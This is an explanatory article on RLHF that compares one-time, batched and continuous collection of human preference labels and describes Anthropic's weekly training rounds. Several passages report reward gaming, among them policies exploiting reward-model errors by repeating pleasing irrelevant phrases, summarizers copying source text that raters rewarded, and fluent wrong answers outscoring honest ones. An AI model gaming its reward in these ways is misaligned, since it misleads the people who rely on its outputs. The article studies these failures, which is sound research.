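# Collecting Fresh Human Preference Labels in Each Round of Language Model Training: Cost, Logistics and Value

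## Preference labels, reward models and training rounds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. It exists because nobody can write a rule that scores qualities like humor or tact, which almost anyone can judge by comparing two answers. Developers pay people to choose the better answer in many thousands of pairs. They use these choices to train a second neural network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of answer people picked. They then adjust the language model, called the policy in this literature, until its answers score well.

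A developer can buy a stock of these human judgments once and keep training on it, or have judges compare the new model's answers each time the model improves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants, and Meta, which makes the Llama models, have both collected new judgments roughly weekly. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls the repeated procedure effective but "naturally expensive and time-consuming". Whether it is worth the expense depends on why older judgments lose value. The judges have presumably not changed their minds, and the reason lies in how the reward model uses their judgments.

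### What a rater's choice records

A rater is a person paid to compare model responses. A preference label, or comparison, is one rater's judgment of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected these labels. A rater typed a message to the model, read two replies, chose one and continued the conversation from there, so a typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. Raters could also mark how strongly they preferred their choice. Anthropic discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight, so each training example contained only a prompt, the preferred reply and the rejected one.

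Chaudhari and colleagues argue that choosing between two answers takes less effort than giving each an absolute score, and produces fewer inconsistencies. Rankings also provide more data, since ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, while scoring them gives four data points. The gain in consistency is uncertain, though, because Chaudhari and colleagues also cite earlier work in which raters agreed with one another no more often on preferences than on ratings. Preference labels also don't record the rater's reasons. If a rater rejects a joke about a profession, the label doesn't show whether they objected to the joke, the profession or the people in it.

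### From choices to scores

To turn a heap of wins and losses into numbers, developers mostly use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of response A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid converts the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%. A gap of 2 in A's favor gives 88%, meaning that about 88 of every 100 raters would pick A. A gap of 0.2 gives only 55%. Raters see little or no difference between the responses in such a near-tie, so one label on it carries very little information. Even 400 independent judgments of the same pair have a margin of error of about five percentage points, so a 55% majority would be barely distinguishable from chance. In practice, nobody collects 400 judgments of one pair, and the reward model instead learns by pooling weak evidence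 across many prompts and responses.

A reward model's prediction of which of two responses people will prefer depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Anthropic's researchers convert these differences into Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. One point of score is about 174 Elo, so a difference of 2 is about 350 Elo.

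The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, with its output layer swapped for one that emits a single number. Training then lowers the following loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)).

If the reward model scores A 2 points above B, the loss is 0.13 when the rater picks A and 2.13 when the rater picks B. The gradient on the two scores is also about seven times as large when the rater picks B (0.88 against 0.12), so a label that contradicts a confident prediction changes the model more than one that confirms it. With a gap of 0.2, the losses are 0.60 and 0.80, and the rater's choice makes much less difference.

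Bai and colleagues checked whether the resulting probabilities matched raters' choices. The match was very good for a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, while a model also trained on comparisons about harmful behavior was slightly under-confident. The check used held-out comparisons from the same collection, so the responses resembled those in training.

### Training the policy

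In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language model is a policy because, for any prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and so to each possible response. To train it, a developer has it respond to a prompt and scores the response with the reward model. An algorithm then raises the probability of responses that scored well and lowers the probability of those that scored badly. The most common algorithm is proximal policy optimization, which limits how much each update can change the policy.

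The reward model stays frozen during all this, and no person reads anything, which saves labor. Anthropic's runs on its early data used about 506,000 prompts, 369,000 of them written by a language model. The total is more than three times the number of comparisons its raters had supplied by then.

Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for moving too far from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, multiplied by a weight, β. A higher β keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

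Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It makes the winning response in each comparison more probable and the losing one less probable, relative to the starting model. Developers often run DPO once on a stored set of labels, but they can also run it in rounds on new labels, as Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) propose in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*.

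### Why a reward model goes out of date

Preference labels cover a tiny fraction of the responses a language model can write. Chaudhari and colleagues give the example of a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which has more than 10^450 possible responses of 100 tokens. Raters will have seen perhaps a hundred thousand pairs. Countless scoring functions fit those pairs equally well but give different scores to other responses, and the reward model is one of them. Its scores are trustworthy near the responses that raters judged, which are the kind that a particular model tended to write when it was sampled.

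Training then moves the policy toward high-scoring responses, where labels are scarcest because raters were unlikely to see responses that the starting model rarely wrote. Bai and colleagues found their reward models less reliable at high scores and attributed this to the shortage of data there. So the policy ends up producing responses whose scores rest mostly on extrapolation.

The reward model's errors there matter because training favors the responses it overrates. Chaudhari and colleagues show that under the best possible policy for the penalized objective, the probability of a response is proportional to its probability under the starting model times e^(score/β). Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write two equally good answers, and the reward model overrates one by 2 points. With β at 1, the ideal policy writes the overrated answer e², or about seven, times as often as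 the other. With β at 0.5, it does so about 55 times as often. Random errors do not average out, because the policy writes overrated responses more often and underrated ones less often. Real training runs stop well short of that ideal, but they move toward it. A higher β reduces the effect, but it also keeps the policy closer to the starting model and so gives up some of the real improvement.

Xiong and colleagues mention that such errors can lead policies to repeat pleasing, irrelevant phrases because the phrases score well. Reward models can be badly wrong on unfamiliar text. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote two replies to a question about how American presidential elections work. One admitted to not knowing and suggested a web search, and the other was a fluent account of the Electoral College with mistakes in it. The reward models scored the fluent reply much higher. Bai and colleagues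 suspect that this happened partly because raters had only compared text written by models.

A reward model's age is better measured by how far the policy has moved than by time. A year-old reward model works as well as it did when it was new if nobody has trained the policy since. A reward model can also be stale for some prompts and fine for others. In one Anthropic run, the policy's scores on prompts that invited harmful answers had climbed to the upper edge of the range that the labels covered, while its scores on ordinary requests for help were still well inside it.

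Static labels are comparisons that a developer collected once, from earlier or other models, and reuses. Fresh labels are comparisons of responses from the latest policy or a near predecessor. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds that more static labels improve the reward model's fit on the responses it already covers. Labels on responses closer to the current policy's outputs reduce the mismatch between the reward model's training data and those outputs. The analysis does not give a rule for how many labels to buy.

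Fresh labels do not fix every reward-model error, however, because some errors come from the raters, and raters who are persuaded by confident nonsense will be persuaded by it in new responses too. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common faults in preference data, including long answers that look more helpful than they are and fluent wrong answers that beat correct ones. For these it recommends measures such as fact-checking, expert labels and evaluations that control for length. It recommends repeated data collection, along with adversarial prompts, for the separate problem of a policy that produces unusual outputs.

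### One round, in order

A round is one full cycle of collecting labels on the current model's responses, refitting the reward model and retraining the policy. Put together from Anthropic's description and the more formal one in Li, Oh and Li (2025), *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, it goes like this:

1. The developer connects the latest policy to the rating interface, where it generates pairs of responses to prompts. At Anthropic the raters wrote the prompts as they chatted.
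2. Raters choose between the responses, and the comparisons pile up for as long as the schedule allows.
3. The developer adds the new comparisons to all the earlier ones.
4. The developer fits a new reward model to the enlarged set.
5. With that reward model frozen, the developer trains a new policy against it.
6. The new policy takes the old one's place in the rating interface, and the next round begins.

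The old labels stay in the training data at step 3 because the new comparisons are mostly between two decent answers. A reward model trained only on these would have little information about bad answers if the policy drifted back toward them.

Steps 4 and 5 often start from the original networks instead of the previous round's. Anthropic retrained this way in each round, as did a Google DeepMind team (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) when it tested this kind of schedule in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. The paper notes that shorter rounds improve the result but require training more models, until the computing becomes onerous. The cost of a round therefore includes computing as well as raters' time.

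RLHF makes step 1 harder because it makes a policy's responses more alike, and a policy that always answers the same way gives raters little to choose between. Anthropic partly got around this by putting several versions of the model, from different rounds and different points in training, into the interface at once. Li and colleagues describe a related problem in which the policy almost never writes the best answer to a prompt, so ordinary sampling may never show raters that answer, however many rounds the developer pays for.

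Fresh labels are also always slightly out of date, because they are based on outputs the policy produced before it trained on them. Developers hope the policy changes little enough in one round for the reward model to remain accurate.

### Three things called "online"

Much of the research on this subject uses the word "online", but the field has no unified definition of it, as Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) concede in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. The word refers to at least three different practices.

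One is the round just described, in which people label the latest model's outputs. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, uses "online RLHF" to mean collecting additional preference data adaptively and "offline RLHF" to mean using a dataset that already exists. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses the terms the same way.

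Gao and colleagues count reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model as online, because the reward model scores each response as the policy produces it. They class DPO, in its usual form, as offline. They acknowledge that other researchers call training against a fixed reward model offline, because a frozen model cannot keep substituting for human judgment. Under Gao and colleagues' definition, a developer could train online for months after it stopped collecting human labels.

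Others reserve the word for a continuous stream, in which each new label slightly changes both the reward model and the policy. Asghari and colleagues come close to this with an online method that updates both models after every 64 choices. The choices come from a simulated rater, a large reward model that Google fitted to human feedback. Asghari and colleagues call the cycle of collecting labels, refitting the reward model and retraining the policy "periodic" RLHF.

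In that vocabulary, Anthropic's rounds were periodic, but Bai and colleagues called them "iterated online RLHF". They noted that their use of "online" was unconventional because they trained a new model in each iteration instead of continuing to update the same one. An experiment in which "online" training beats "offline" training is evidence for paying raters again only if people, not a reward model, supplied the new labels.

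## One-time, batched and continuous label collection

Developers can collect preference labels once, in batches or continuously. These schedules differ in whether raters ever see responses from the improved policy, and in whether the reward model changes while the policy is training.

- One-time collection: the developer gathers all the labels before training the policy, fits the reward model and does not go back to the raters.
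- Batched collection: the developer repeats the round described above, sending raters a new batch of responses each time and keeping the reward model frozen while the policy trains.
- Continuous collection: raters label the policy's responses while it trains, and the developer refits the reward model repeatedly within a single run.

One-time collection is the easiest to organize, because raters do one stretch of work and the rating website and training programs never have to run at the same time. With batches, the developer also has to call raters back and make sure they still judge as they did last time. Continuous collection needs raters on duty for as long as the policy trains, and software that sends them responses and returns their labels, with little time for anyone to check the labels. But it has the shortest label lag, the time between sampling responses for rating and training on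 the resulting labels.

### Continuous collection: robots, games and GPT-2

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues collected labels continuously to teach neural networks to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Raters watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one in which better things happened. Three processes ran at once. The policy acted and learned from the reward model's current scores, a second process sent pairs of clips to raters, and the reward model trained on the raters' choices. Each robot task used 700 labels and each Atari game used 5,500. Raters took three to five seconds per pair, so a task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time.

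Christiano and colleagues collected these labels faster early in training than later. For the robots, they collected a quarter of the labels from an untrained policy and then gradually slowed the rate. For Atari, they began with 500 labels and roughly halved the rate after 5 million frames. They trained the Atari reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so by the end of a 5,500-label run it no longer used the first 2,500.

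Under a continuous schedule, a rater's working hours affect what the policy learns, and raters did not follow the planned rate exactly. They signed up for slots in a shared spreadsheet, and when the server ran out of clips they had to wait a minute and refresh the page. On one robot task, the policy improved irregularly because one rater departed from the usual schedule. On the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues suspected that uneven labeling had concentrated the labels in narrow parts of the game.

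Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Two style tasks involved continuing a passage in a happy tone or with vivid physical description. The other two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and news articles. Raters hired through Scale AI, a data-labeling company, picked the best of four responses, and each pick counted as one label. The main style runs used 5,000 to 20,000 labels, and the summary runs used 15,000, 30,000 or 60,000.

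A formula tied the labels to the training. A run had 2 million episodes, in each of which the policy wrote one response and received a score. Before episode n, the run needed at least this many labels:

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

Here N₀ is the number of labels at the start and N the final total. A run that starts with 10,000 labels and ends with 60,000 would need 47,500 by the halfway point, so raters do most of their work early. Training paused whenever there were fewer labels than required. To make pauses rarer, the software kept at least 1,000 requests waiting for raters. After the first fit, it refitted the reward model 19 times, each time on all the labels so far. In the example, it would refit about every 2,600 labels.

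Continuous collection helped on the summaries but not on the style tasks. With 5,000 labels each, one-time and continuous collection produced equally good happy passages, and the descriptive ones split 48 to 52. With 60,000 labels, judges preferred the continuous version's summaries for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, which doesn't match its results table. These margins are uncertain, since the 60,000-label Reddit model lost to the 30,000-label one, 40% to 60%, in the same evaluation. Ziegler and colleagues considered it expensive to repeat runs with human raters to measure the noise.

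The researchers reported that a bug in labeling, reward-model fitting or policy training broke the whole run, because all three ran together. They often had to switch to one-time collection to find a fault, then switch back. Quality control also suffered. Scale AI tested its raters by mixing in questions with known answers, but these used responses from the starting model, so they stopped resembling the real questions as the policy changed. By the time the system identified a poor rater, some of that rater's labels might already have been used to train the reward model.

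In the most serious failure, the summarization models trained purely by reinforcement learning mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Raters preferred their summaries to human-written ones, by 96% to 4% on Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. They blamed the continuous schedule for their failure to catch this in time and proposed collecting labels in batches in future work.

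### Batches: four reward models for Reddit summaries

An OpenAI team that included several of the same researchers made that change in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020). They sent large batches of paired summaries to raters and retrained on all the labels collected so far. They also changed how they worked with raters, training them on examples with immediate feedback, answering questions in a shared chat room, holding office hours and dismissing the weakest performers. Before seeing the post or comparing its two summaries, raters wrote down what they thought each summary meant. This slow step was easier to include when no training run depended on getting labels immediately.

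Label quality, measured by how often raters agreed with the researchers, was much better. But the researchers introduced batches and closer supervision at the same time, so the paper's results don't separate their effects. The rating task also changed from picking the best of four to comparing two, which makes the agreement rates in the two projects hard to compare.

The batches were irregular. Stiennon and colleagues list the labels used for each of four successive generations of reward model. The totals are 10,790, 41,914, 47,145 and 64,709 (the dataset they released has 64,832). The second generation therefore added about 31,000 labels and the third only about 5,000. The researchers had no systematic plan for which models to sample and chose "what seemed best at the time".

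Most of the labels were not especially fresh either, since fewer than a quarter of the final 64,709 comparisons (about 14,700) included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The summaries in the rest came from supervised models, human writers, and a method that samples many summaries and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

The last batch included policies far enough from the supervised starting model to be useful. Raters judged responses from policies with KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 from that model, and the final policy of the same size, trained against the last reward model, ended at 18.0. However, two policies can move equally far from the starting model in different directions. No training label covered the final policy's own responses, which is always the case under a batched schedule because labeling them would start another round.

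### Nearly one-time: InstructGPT

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. For this work, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 raters through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). They kept the team small to stay in close contact with it.

The reward model's training set covered 33,207 prompts, 6,623 written by raters and 26,584 by customers. For each prompt, a rater ranked four to nine responses, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues give no exact total, but these ranges put it between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. The higher figure would overstate the amount of evidence, because pairs from one ranking come from one person reading one prompt and are closely related. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together as if they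 were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

Ouyang and colleagues mention that a developer can repeat the collection on the current best policy, but most of their own comparisons came from supervised models and only "some" from policies trained by reinforcement learning. They give no count. The prompts were fresher than the responses, because customers had typed most of them into an earlier InstructGPT model. A developer can keep up with what users ask for while rating few of the newest policy's answers. This helps if the reward model goes wrong on unfamiliar requests, but it helps less if the policy finds new ways to score well on familiar ones.

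### The argument for batches

None of these four papers directly compared batched and continuous collection. Ziegler and colleagues support batching by citing a 2016 study of dialogue systems by Jiwei Li and others, in which the two methods performed about equally well in simulation. The rest of the case for batching depends on three premises, which are that retraining is expensive, that raters need stable instructions, and that developers must catch errors before training on them. If all three hold, a developer should gather many labels at once, check them, and train before sampling again.

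Frequent retraining takes a lot of computing. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter policy by reinforcement learning. Doing that once for every thousand of their labels would have taken more than 20,000 GPU-days. This counts against small batches but not against continuous collection, which trains the policy only once. Ziegler and colleagues refitted the reward model 19 times during one policy run, whereas a developer who restarts from the original network repeats the whole policy run in each round. Continuous collection may well need less computing than batched collection, but time is lost if the run stops to wait for raters.

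Whether collecting labels is expensive also depends on what it is compared with. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari game took about $25 of computing and $36 of labor at the US minimum wage. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning run took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. A developer who has already paid for the large model may find a few extra rounds affordable, especially if each one improves it noticeably.

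To fit 320 GPU-days of training into a one-day round, a developer needs at least 320 GPUs and a training program that uses them all efficiently. Training would then fill the whole day, so raters would have to work while the next policy trains. Wednesday's run would use Tuesday's labels, which judge the policy that finished training on Monday. By the time Wednesday's policy is ready, those labels are two versions old. They would be only one version old in a longer round that finished rating before training began. The one-day round therefore loses some of the freshness it was meant to provide, unless the policy changes little from one day to the next.

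Stable instructions are important, but collecting labels in batches doesn't guarantee stable labeling. In an early experiment, Ziegler and colleagues asked for scores from 1 to 10, and the scores drifted as raters got used to the changing policy. Comparisons reduce this drift because they don't need a fixed scale. InstructGPT's collection was nearly one-time, yet the researchers still changed the instructions during the project as they worked out what they wanted to measure. With batches, a developer can make such changes between batches, so that everyone labeling a batch follows the same version. The next reward model still trains on all the batches, including those labeled under older instructions.

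A developer may swap in a new policy while raters are halfway through a batch. The labels remain valid because raters are comparing two texts, and it doesn't matter which model wrote them. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately mixed models within their batches, as Anthropic later did. But a mixed batch is harder to interpret. If raters report more near-ties in the second half, the new policy may be writing responses of more even quality, or the raters may be getting careless. The developer needs a record of which model wrote each response, and it also helps to include one kind of comparison that stays the same throughout. In most batches, Stiennon and colleagues included pairs that compared a summary from the supervised model with one written by a person. The raters' preference on these pairs stayed roughly constant, which was evidence that their standards had not drifted.

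The premise about catching errors is the strongest of the three, though batching helps catch fewer errors than one might expect. A developer who finds a careless rater before refitting the reward model can drop that person's labels, while in a continuous run the policy may already have been trained on them. But Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out raters with poorer agreement did not help, and that removing low-confidence labels made the reward model less accurate. Random carelessness seems to matter less than a mistake many raters share, such as rewarding copied text. A pause between batches helps with shared mistakes only if a researcher uses it to read the responses.

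Some errors come from bugs rather than labels. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to write what raters liked least. Raters had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after the run had ended. Batched collection would not have prevented this, since reversing the sign of a frozen reward model does the same damage. A continuous schedule at least shows people the policy's current output during training, and Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any rater stop a faulty run. Under a batched schedule, raters would not see such a policy's output until the next batch, and only if the developer included it.

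A one-day round also leaves only hours for checking labels. If the checks take two days, the developer has to train on unchecked labels, much as in a continuous run. Recovery is simpler, though, because the developer can delete the bad labels, refit the reward model and repeat one day's training, as long as someone finds the fault before the developer has trained several more policies on those labels.

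## Anthropic's weekly rounds for its helpful and harmless assistants

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran these rounds for roughly five weeks, at about a week each, in the final phase of a longer project to train a chat assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. By then their raters had supplied about 140,000 comparisons of responses from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The weekly labels were a small addition to this static data, which affects how much they could be expected to improve the assistant.

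### The chat task

Bai and colleagues argue that human feedback is most useful where people have strong intuitions that are hard to turn into rules. They chose open conversation because almost any text task can take that form. A rater might ask for advice, an edit to an essay or an answer to a question. At each turn, the rater saw two responses, sometimes from one model and sometimes from two, and had to pick the more helpful and honest one. Nearly all the models had 52 billion parameters.

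A typical conversation had about four comparisons, each with a longer history than the one before, because the chosen response became part of the conversation. The reward model took the whole history as input but scored only the last response. It was slightly more accurate on the opening exchange and about equally accurate on all the later ones, so labels from late in a conversation weren't much harder to learn from. The labels from one conversation aren't independent evidence, though, since one person chose them all while talking about one subject.

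Bai and colleagues mostly let raters decide what "helpful" meant, hoping that a large and varied set of labels would be worth as much as a smaller, carefully checked one. They did tell raters not to reward invented facts or web links, and to choose near the middle of the preference scale when two responses were equally good or bad. Since Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences, many near-ties never reached the reward model. The published counts therefore understate how many choices the raters made, and Bai and colleagues don't report by how much.

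In a second task, called red-teaming, raters tried to provoke a model into harmful behavior. They used nearly the same interface, except that they picked the more harmful response.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces Anthropic's interface as an early example of a tool for collecting human preferences. It describes the design of such interfaces as "more of an art than a science" because researchers have done little research on how small changes affect what users do. Anthropic built this interface only to gather training data, unlike a consumer product that occasionally shows a user two answers.

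### Three sets of comparisons

Bai and colleagues sort their labels by the kind of model that wrote the responses.

| Set | What wrote the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same model, showing the best of several attempts | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Policies trained by reinforcement learning | 22,000 | none |
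| Total | | 118,000 | 44,000 |

Context distillation is a cheap way to get a passable assistant before any human labels exist. The researchers placed sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant before a text and recorded the model's predictions for that text. They then trained the model to make the same predictions without the samples. At the start of the project, the resulting model was the only one they had to offer raters.

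Once raters had labeled enough responses from the context-distilled model, Anthropic could fit a first reward model and use it for rejection sampling. The context-distilled model wrote several responses to each message, most often 16, and the rater saw only the one that the reward model scored highest. This improves the responses without changing the language model. Bai and colleagues compared 1, 4, 16 and 64 responses per message, and raters clearly preferred the models that had more responses to choose from.

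Rejection sampling uses a lot of computing during rating. If both responses come from a best-of-16 model, it has to write 32 responses for a single choice. The interface also can't display the text as the model writes it, because the system can't pick the best response until all of them are complete, so raters had to wait.

Reinforcement learning uses extra computing during training so that the policy can then produce a good response in one attempt. Bai and colleagues estimate, "very roughly and heuristically", that their online policies did about as well as best-of-64 sampling or better. The 22,000 online comparisons used responses from these policies, and averaged about 4,400 comparisons, or 1,100 conversations, a week.

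The online set also includes comparisons between a model response and an edited version of it. During this phase, Anthropic let the raters it had hired through Upwork edit a response, then stored the edited version as the winner over the original, in place of the rater's choice between two model responses. Bai and colleagues put these at less than 10% of the online data, or at most about 2,200 comparisons.

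It may seem odd to go to this trouble for 22,000 helpfulness labels when 96,000 were already in hand. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula for how accurately a reward model predicts raters' choices on the earlier helpfulness labels:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

Here P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the labels adds about one percentage point, and going from 96,000 to 118,000 adds about 0.3 points. More labels of the old kind would have added almost nothing, so the case for the weekly rounds depends on the new labels being of a different kind.

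The missing red-teaming labels are harder to justify on these grounds. One of Anthropic's policies had already reached the upper edge of the range its labels covered on harmful prompts, so the argument for fresh labels applied most strongly there. Bai and colleagues considered collecting more and saw a problem with their task design. A flat refusal is an easy way to avoid harm and hard to improve on. Because raters had been picking the worse response, the labels taught the model what to avoid but little about how to reply thoughtfully to a harmful request. They planned to have raters pick the best response in future. Meanwhile, they partly corrected the imbalance by training the policy on a larger share of ordinary requests.

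### Retraining every week

Each week the researchers had raters compare responses from their newest policies, then retrained the reward models and policies "from scratch" using the old and new labels together. The reward model was trained in three phases, first to predict ordinary text, then to rank material from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and finally to predict raters' choices in a single pass through their comparisons. Only the last phase used the raters' labels, so presumably only that phase was repeated each week. The policy's training started from the context-distilled model.

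If one week's policy picks up a bad habit, going back to the same starting point keeps the next policy from inheriting it through its weights, though some of that week's labels will be judgments of responses that show the habit. The disadvantage is that restarting takes more computing. Bai and colleagues did not try updating one reward model and one policy continuously, and they list it as something to explore.

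The first week's labels made up about 3% of the mixture. After five weeks, the online labels made up about 14% of it, or 19% of the helpfulness part. Old and new comparisons counted equally. Even a few thousand labels can change a reward model's scores in a region that had almost no labels before. Bai and colleagues expected the new labels to fill in the top of the score range, making the next reward model more reliable there.

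Bai and colleagues have evidence for part of this argument. When the final reward model scored held-out responses from the three sets, the scores rose from base to rejection sampling to online, so the new labels did cover the top of the range better. But these scores are not independent evidence of quality, because the online policies had trained against earlier reward models that shared most of the final model's labels. Some of the apparent rise in quality could come from errors the reward models have in common. The raters' choices are better evidence. They clearly preferred the online models to models trained only on static labels, although Anthropic had also improved its training settings by then and used about 20% more labels. Bai and colleagues ran a separate experiment with equal numbers of labels to rule out those explanations.

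There is weaker evidence that each round makes the reward model more reliable at high scores. Even for the final online policies, the reward model predicted much larger gains than raters' choices showed.

### Several snapshots in the interface

Anthropic put policies of different ages in the interface together to keep the comparisons varied. Some had also been trained on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data. Bai and colleagues say only that using several policies at once "perhaps" made the labels more diverse.

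It also let them track progress without paying for a separate evaluation. Whenever a rater compared responses from two different models, the choice was a training label and also a win for one of the models. The researchers could turn these wins into Elo scores with the chess formula, in which

difference in Elo = 400 × log₁₀(win rate / loss rate).

Suppose this week's policy wins 640 of 1,000 comparisons with last week's. That 64% win rate puts it 100 Elo points ahead. If it wins only half, the researchers learn that the week's work changed little, but they still have 1,000 labels.

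These comparisons also let Anthropic find that its reward model overestimated how much its policies had improved. Bai and colleagues took snapshots of the final policies during training and compared the Elo gains that the reward model predicted with those that raters' choices implied. The two sets of gains were measured on different conversations. In training, the policy wrote one response at the end of a conversation that other models had held, while with raters, the two models being compared wrote all the assistant's turns. When the researchers had the reward model score the raters' conversations, a good part of the gap disappeared. Some of the rest may come from adding up score differences. If B beats A by 2 points and C beats B by 2, C's true lead over A may well be less than 4.

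Elo scores from different months aren't safe to compare, because raters may get used to better models. Context-distilled models had closer Elo scores in this project than similar models had in an earlier Anthropic project. Bai and colleagues think the main cause was a change in how they sampled responses, but they also suspect that raters who had spent weeks with better models had come to expect more.

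### The raters

Bai and colleagues first recruited workers in the United States with the "Masters" qualification on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for a fixed price each. They also tried the site's general and international workers. Those workers' labels looked considerably worse in spot checks, but the team did not study the difference systematically.

About 20 raters produced around 80% of the data at first, so the researchers vetted only those 20. They read the raters' conversations and looked for sophistication and variety, because they thought people who write well and ask interesting questions are probably good judges of answers. They did not select raters for agreement with their own choices, and that agreement was only about 63% when they measured it later. They kept the raters who passed as a "select" group and banned a few whose work was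 very poor.

Anthropic also hired through Upwork, where clients can pay by the hour, which made it easier to get careful, high-quality conversations. The Mechanical Turk raters, who earned a fixed amount per task, worked faster and took on more tasks. The select group grew to around 30 people, about half from each site. In a typical week, the Mechanical Turk raters supplied 80% to 85% of the group's comparisons.

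Bai and colleagues don't say how many of the online labels each rater produced. If the select group did all 4,400 in a week, each Mechanical Turk rater would have made about 240 comparisons, over around 60 conversations, and each Upwork rater about 50, over around 13. About 15 people would then have had the most influence on how the reward model scored answers at the top of its range. Of the 28 select raters who answered an anonymous survey, 23 were between 25 and 44 years old, and 20 had at least a college degree.

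When raters are paid a fixed price per task, a slower model can reduce their hourly earnings. The rejection-sampling models had this effect, and Anthropic raised the price after raters told the researchers. It also frequently paid bonuses to Mechanical Turk raters who ran into technical faults.

The researchers heard these complaints through a Slack channel that they used every day. They also used it to announce new tasks, discuss difficult cases and hear about bugs. Partway through the project, they posted a list of things for raters to try, such as pasting in a long document and asking questions about it, requesting a very short or very long answer, or having the model write something paragraph by paragraph. These suggestions affected the training prompts as well as the labels, because Anthropic reused the raters' side of the conversations as prompts when it trained the policies.

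A second, larger pool of Mechanical Turk workers did mostly red-teaming, on a less regular schedule.

Both the models and the raters changed during the project. Bai and colleagues think the raters' work probably improved, and they note that this makes the weekly rounds harder to judge. The online labels were collected last, so they came from the most practiced raters.

### Why accuracy fell from 74% to 67%

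After the final round, Bai and colleagues tested the reward model, which they had trained on all three sets, on comparisons held out from each. It gave the higher score to the response the rater had chosen 74% of the time on the base set, 70% on the rejection-sampling set and 67% on the online set, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The formula that turns score gaps into probabilities gives an idea of the size of this fall. If every pair in a set had the same score gap and the reward model were perfectly calibrated, an accuracy of 74% would mean a gap of about 1.05 points (180 Elo), and 67% would mean about 0.71 points (120 Elo). Real gaps vary a great deal from pair to pair, but the typical online comparison was evidently closer than the typical base comparison.

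Bai and colleagues concluded that responses become harder to tell apart as they get better. They found this encouraging and expected online training to beat rejection sampling in the long run. Their optimism makes sense if the reward model makes errors because it has seen few responses this good, since more labels of the same kind would fix that. But it might also make errors because raters find these responses hard to compare. When two responses are nearly tied, different people choose differently, and no amount of data will let a reward model predict their choices reliably, so each new label would improve it less than the last.

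The three percentages aren't enough to tell which of these is happening. Bai and colleagues show that accuracy drops when they keep only pairs in which both responses score highly. They attribute this to both causes and to the greater skill needed to judge sophisticated answers. They also discouraged raters from repeating themselves, so experienced raters may have moved toward unusual topics where any comparison is difficult. Having several people judge the same online pairs would help separate these explanations. If they mostly agreed, the reward model would still have something to learn.

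The drop from 70% to 67% may also be partly noise. Bai and colleagues held back 5% of the static labels in their standard split. If they did the same with the online labels, the 67% figure is based on about 1,100 comparisons and has a margin of error of nearly three points. The drop from 74% to 67% is too large to dismiss as noise.

### What Anthropic has disclosed since

Anthropic has published nothing comparable about its later models. It still has people choose between responses, or did until recently. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 with a system card, a document on their training and safety testing. The company states there that workers on data platforms help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". ConductAtlas, a website that compares provisions in companies' documents, quotes almost the same sentence from the card for Claude Opus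 4.8, and the card for Claude Opus 5 still has a section on crowd workers.

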